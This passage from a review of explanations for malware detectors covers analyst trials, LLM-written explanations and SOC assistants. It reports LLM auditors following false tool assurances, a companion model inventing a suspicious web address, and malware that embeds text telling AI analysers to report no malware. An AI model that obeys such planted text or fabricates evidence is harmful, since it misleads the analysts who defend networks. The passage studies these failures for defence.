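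Both trials found that counterfactuals improved accuracy. The toy detector from earlier shows that they could also help against some kinds of evasion. In Case 1, with its four strong additions, the software could show the analyst that the program would have been classified as malicious without its spell checker, which is easier to judge than a list of numbers. In Case 3, with its 36 additions of −0.1 each, the software would have to remove seven additions to reverse the verdict. ExTriage couldn't offer this counterfactual because it allows changes to at most four features. In Case 2, with its hidden indicators, the software could show that the program would be classified as malicious if it contacted a known bad address, but the same is true of harmless programs with the same features.

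### The missing trial

A limited search found no study that gave security analysts evasive inputs both with and without explanations. Each study above lacks at least one part of that design.

| Study | Did security staff judge cases? | Was there a comparison without explanations? | Were any inputs evasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | Yes, at work | No, an older tool came before the new one | None identified |
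| Moosmann and colleagues | Yes | No attributions at all | None described |
| Bhusal and colleagues | No, they commented on explanations | No | Yes, an altered picture |
| Mink and colleagues | No | No | No inputs |
| Eriksson and Grov | No, they discussed sample alerts | Yes, in the discussion | No |
| Rastogi and colleagues | No | No | None described |
| Poinkar and Kazi | Yes | Yes | Only in the software test |
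| Rajhans | Yes, with students | No | None described |

A trial to fill the gap would start with malicious programs that a real detector classifies as benign but that still do harm when run. Some should evade the detector through a few additions with strong effects, some through many additions with weak effects, and some by hiding signs of malice, because the three methods leave different traces. The researchers would mix in harmless programs, including many whose explanations look odd for ordinary reasons, so that analysts couldn't succeed by rejecting every file with a strange explanation.

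Each analyst would judge half the files with only the verdict and score, and the other half with attributions as well. The order and choice of files would vary between analysts. They would use their normal tools under a realistic time limit and decide whether to close or escalate each file. Some analysts should know that the set contains evasive files and others should not, since people told about a possible fault may look for it. A third condition could show attributions taken from a different file. If these helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from making people look harder, not from the information in the explanation.

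The trial would have to measure both the share of evasive files and the share of harmless files that analysts escalate. Suppose that without attributions, analysts escalate 30% of evasive files and 10% of harmless ones, and that with attributions, they escalate 45% of evasive files and 15% of harmless ones. They would catch 50% more attacks but also escalate 50% more harmless files, so an escalated file would be no more likely to be evasive than before. If they escalated 45% of evasive files but still only 10% of harmless ones, the attributions would have helped them distinguish evasive files from harmless ones.

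Such a trial need not be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

decisions about evasive files. For a rise from 30% to 45%, $n$ is about 160. Twenty analysts could supply that many if each judged eight evasive files in each condition, though the researchers would need more if some files were much harder than others. With 16 evasive files among 80 and five minutes for each, the work would take an analyst nearly seven hours. ExTriage's trial had 24 analysts, so the numbers are within reach.

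One file in five would still be evasive, far more than in a real SOC, and the attributions would be on screen whether or not the analyst wanted them. With management's agreement, a second stage could place a few disarmed evasive files in a SOC's normal review queue and log what analysts open, as the Sandia researchers did. If reading attributions raised the share of evasive files caught by 15 percentage points, but analysts opened them for only a quarter of files, as they did for events after the new tool arrived at Sandia, the overall gain would be about four points.

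## Explanations written or read by language models

Analysts who ignore a chart of attributions may still read a paragraph. Newer tools therefore pass attributions to a language model, which explains the verdict in ordinary sentences. Other tools have the model investigate the alert by querying logs and reputation services, then draft the report that the analyst files. Ndichu and colleagues' survey of alert screening includes 87 core studies, 20 of which study language models and together cover every stage of screening.

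Language models are usually trained on plenty of writing about malware, so they may recognise that a benign verdict is based on features unrelated to safety. But they can also produce a plausible reason for a feature that would otherwise look odd.

### From attributions to a paragraph

*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (Gravereaux and Islam, 2025) describes such a tool, built for a detector trained on the EMBER dataset. The tool computes a SHAP value for each of 2,381 features and adds up the values within groups, such as text strings and byte frequencies. It then gives a small language model the score, the label and the five groups with the largest totals. Group totals like these could expose an attack like Case 3 of the toy example.

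One detector labelled the suspicious PDF converter described earlier as benign, with a raw score of −2.6. Suppose another detector raises an alert about the same file, and a language model has to explain the benign verdict from the five largest attributions.

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Command that deletes backup copies | +1.6 |
| Menu text in 14 languages | −1.4 |
| Instruction to start the program at every login | +1.1 |
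| Icons | −1.1 |
| Spaces as a share of all bytes | −0.9 |

The model could write a reassuring paragraph:

> This appears to be finished commercial software. It has menus in 14 languages and a full set of icons, and its startup and backup functions are typical of desktop programs.

It could also write a critical one:

> The benign verdict rests mainly on menus and icons, which do not show that a program is safe. The program also deletes backup copies, which a PDF converter has no obvious reason to do.

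The reassuring paragraph leaves out the mismatch. It describes menu text as a sign of quality and a command that deletes backups as a "backup function". An analyst who saw the list might have paused over the +1.6. The critical paragraph points out the outweighed indicator.

Neither paragraph can mention the features that the software left out. The baseline of −0.5 and the five attributions add up to −1.2, so the other features account for −1.4, more than half of the final score. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system that looks for bank customers who move stolen money. The language model gets 10 of 280 SHAP values, and its prompt restricts it to those features. This discourages invented reasons but also stops the model from using evidence from the other 270.

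Real explanations can go wrong in similar ways. In one of Gravereaux and Islam's examples, a header feature pushed a file's score slightly towards "malicious" (+0.37). The language model wrote that this feature had a low entropy of 3.58, which might indicate clean content. That reverses the feature's direction, and 3.58 matches the size of the attribution for byte frequencies (−3.58). The model had only 1.1 billion parameters, so a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. Gravereaux and Islam scored the explanations by their similarity to reference texts, but a sentence with the direction reversed can still be very similar to the correct one. They did not test the explanations on analysts.

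*ExAI5G* (2026) provides a subtler example. A language model explained why a detector had classified some network traffic as a denial-of-service attack. One reason was a large "tcp.stream" value of 598,269, which the explanation treated as a count. The researchers praised the explanation for its security context, including a "high volume of simultaneous connections". But in Wireshark, the traffic analysis program that uses this field name, tcp.stream is a serial number for each connection in a recording, so a high value only means that the connection came late. The feature with the highest average attribution was the time since the recording began, so the detector may have learned when the attacks took place instead of what they looked like. An analyst who knew the field names could have spotted this in the raw list, but the written explanation made an artefact of the recording seem like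 evidence of an attack.

### Asking for a reason or a judgement

The wording of the request may affect which kind of paragraph the model writes. For example, "Explain why the detector judged this file benign" implies that there is a good reason for the judgment.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this kind of request outside security. The researchers' software adjusted power generation to follow German electricity demand, and a language model explained each decision in one sentence. For each model, they selected 20 cases in which the software moved generation the wrong way even though its own planner had ranked an option in the opposite direction higher. The explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the decision in 16 of the 20 cases, and those from Gemini did so in 19.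 The numbers in the explanations were correct.

In another test, Raval and colleagues fed the software false demand readings for ten time steps. None of the 30 explanations from the three models flagged a problem. But the false readings shifted the software's estimate of demand by at most 490 megawatts, not much more than its normal error of about 403. The researchers did not check whether a simple statistical test would have detected the change.

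The prompt also discouraged criticism, since the model had to explain why the software had chosen an action and focus on practical implications instead of the maths. The researchers therefore regard the rates as upper bounds. They did not test human operators, so it's unknown whether the well-written but wrong explanations would have misled anyone. They suggest asking the model to assess whether the action was justified, or to compare it with the next-best option, but have not tested either. A SOC could similarly ask for the best case for a malicious verdict alongside every explanation of a benign one.

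### A companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model companion that investigates alerts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built the companion to follow the SOC's usual procedure. It reads the alert, searches the logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report with a verdict, but it cannot change anything in the SOC's systems. Six experienced analysts chose when to use it, and the researchers analysed 108 of their tickets from April to July 2026.

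The published totals imply this breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's draft | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In seven tickets, the companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. In one of them, the companion made a clear error, which the analyst caught. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a user's internet address. The alert included a link to a known password-stealing program as background, because such programs also use these services. The companion treated the program as if it had been on the computer, although it had written in its own draft that the logs contained no matching activity.

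The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much a clean reputation for the sender's address should count against a signature match for malicious traffic. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from large cloud providers, and the analysts closed the tickets as benign. Closing them was reasonable given the block, but a clean address is weak evidence of good intent because attackers can rent cloud servers too.

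The top row of the table matters more for evasion. Analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts. The analysts may have been right every time, but nobody independently re-investigated the tickets. Every ticket also began with an alert, so the study did not cover attacks that raised no alert. Banstola and colleagues do not describe any of the inputs as evasive, and the companion worked from logs and lookups, not a detector's attributions.

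Analysts used knowledge that the companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that they closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of alert about Cloudflare tunnels, which give outsiders access to a computer behind a firewall. The analysts knew that students on the network often set up such tunnels. A model given only the general indicators would keep treating the tunnels as suspicious.

The companion also once invented a web address that fitted the pattern in the alert and listed it as a suspicious indicator. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real search result. The analyst found this out by asking where the address had come from, but analysts sent follow-up messages of any kind in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

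### Do language models trust a tool's assurances?

People often accept a model's wrong answers, and a language model that reads a detector's output could make the same mistake. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that audit C and C++ code for security flaws. They used pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one after programmers had fixed it. Each model judged whether a function was safe under up to six conditions:

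- no notes from an analysis tool
- all of the tool's true notes
- only true notes about the part of the code that the fix affected
- only true notes about other parts
- a false assurance that a missing safety check was present
- a false alarm that an existing check was missing

The models had access to code that contradicted the false notes. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the difference in results came from whether the notes were true and not just from their presence.

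False assurances reduced the share of flawed functions that the model deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. In a replication with seven newer models, the share fell significantly for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led the model to the supposedly missing check, which was there.

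Some models flag almost everything, so accuracy alone can hide how much they trust the notes. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A=\bigl[P(\text{safe}\mid\text{false assurance})-P(\text{safe}\mid\text{true notes})\bigr]-\bigl[P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{false alarm})-P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{true notes})\bigr]$$

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses fixed ones. $A$ is positive when models follow false assurances more than false alarms. It averaged 0.16 across the seven newer models, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

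The models seem to have been able to refute the false assurances but often didn't dispute them. While auditing code, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims initially raised its accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. A separate checking step was more reliable. The model first compared each note with the code, and any claims it refuted were marked in the notes before the audit. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on a fresh set of functions with false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model's gain, from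 78% to 84%, was not significant.

A detector's benign verdict is also an assurance, so a language model may examine it less carefully than a malicious verdict. This is an inference, since Liu and Gao tested neither malware detectors nor attributions. Unlike a false note, an attribution can be true and still mislead. In the PDF converter, menu text really did lower the score, so a step that checked only whether the attribution was true would approve it. The step would also have to check whether menu text is a good reason to consider a program safe.

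### Comparing SHAP with rules

In *CyTReX*, Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026) compare two explanations before a language model uses them. CyTReX handles alerts from networks that control equipment such as solar panels and batteries. A classifier labels the type of attack, and the software explains the label with SHAP and with rules from a simpler model that imitates the classifier. A language model then ranks the possible attacks using both explanations and other evidence.

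The software scores the agreement between SHAP and the rules as

$$S=0.45\,O+0.10\,D+0.45\,C$$

where $O$ is the overlap between their features, $D$ is their agreement on direction, and $C$ is how well the top SHAP features cover those in the rules. It also gives the rules a quality score $Q$, which depends mostly on how closely they imitate the classifier. All these numbers run from 0 to 1. The adjusted confidence is

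$$\text{confidence}\times(0.5+0.5V),\qquad V=\max(S,\;0.5\,Q)$$

Suppose the classifier is 98% confident and $Q$ is 0.9. If SHAP and the rules agree completely, the confidence stays at 98%. If they have nothing in common, $V$ is 0.45 and the confidence falls to 71%. It can never fall below half its original value.

This check could reveal a faulty explanation but is poorly suited to catching evasion. In Case 1 of the toy example, SHAP and a good set of rules would both identify the help menu and spell checker, so the confidence would stay high. The check might work better against an attack that distorted SHAP but not the rules.

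Popoola and colleagues did not test CyTReX on evasive inputs or with analysts. They used six known types of attack and two types of reconnaissance that they had left out of the classifier's training. With the classifier's label but no explanations, the language model's top answer matched the true type in four of the six known cases. After the researchers added SHAP and the rules, the top answer matched in two cases and was "cold restart" in five. When they also added threat intelligence, it matched in one, although they accept some broader answers, such as "denial of service" for a restart. For both types of reconnaissance, the full system's top answer was a replay attack, in which an attacker resends recorded commands. The language model was fairly small (8 billion parameters), but the results show that adding evidence doesn't always improve the answer.

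### Files that address the model

A language model that reads text from a file may treat some of it as instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to exploit this. In June 2025, someone uploaded a malware prototype to VirusTotal with a message telling AI models to abandon their task and report that they had found no malware. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the message and continued their analysis.

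Later attempts were more successful. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text of this kind. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. One malicious script was labelled in a comment as a prime number calculator, and at least four other attackers copied the comment into their own scripts. This false assurance resembles the ones Liu and Gao tested.

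The text must be readable for the trick to work, and Fetterman points out that defenders can therefore always detect it. Developers of harmless programs rarely have any reason to include a message telling an analysis tool that the program is safe, so such a message is a much clearer warning than an odd attribution. But if the model follows the message and leaves it out of the explanation, the analyst may never see it.

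Gravereaux and Islam's tool would be hard to attack in this way, because its language model receives group totals instead of text from the file. A model that reads the file's strings or code can find indicators that the detector missed, but an attacker can also put instructions for the model in the file. Fetterman advises building tools that treat text in a sample as evidence and never as instructions.

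### When prose makes checking easier

A paragraph takes less effort to read than a list of attributions, but it may take more to check. The effort of checking is what matters, as in the maze experiments. To check "its startup and backup functions are typical of desktop programs", an analyst must find out which functions the sentence refers to, what they do, and how they affected the score.

In its first version, the companion reported search results in words, and analysts didn't want to rely on them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original results, so that analysts could check a claim without repeating the search. The language model could not fabricate the screenshots because it produced only text. Analysts had used the companion for three tickets in the first four weeks, and used it for 105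 in the following two months. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those later tickets. Other changes during the study may also have increased use, and higher use doesn't prove that analysts caught more errors.

Attributions could accompany prose in the same way. *NLLog* (2026) presents a detector that rewrites system logs as readable sentences and shows up to 15 of them, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. For the PDF converter, the line "contains a command that deletes backup copies: +1.6" would be almost as easy to read as the reassuring paragraph and much harder to mistake for a sign of safety. The display could add a line for the features not shown, which contributed −1.4.

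Prose explanations are useful for connecting facts, such as a program's stated purpose and a command that doesn't fit it. They are most likely to help an analyst notice evasion if the language model is instructed to assess the detector's verdict rather than justify it, and if each claim appears next to the attribution or log entry that supports it.
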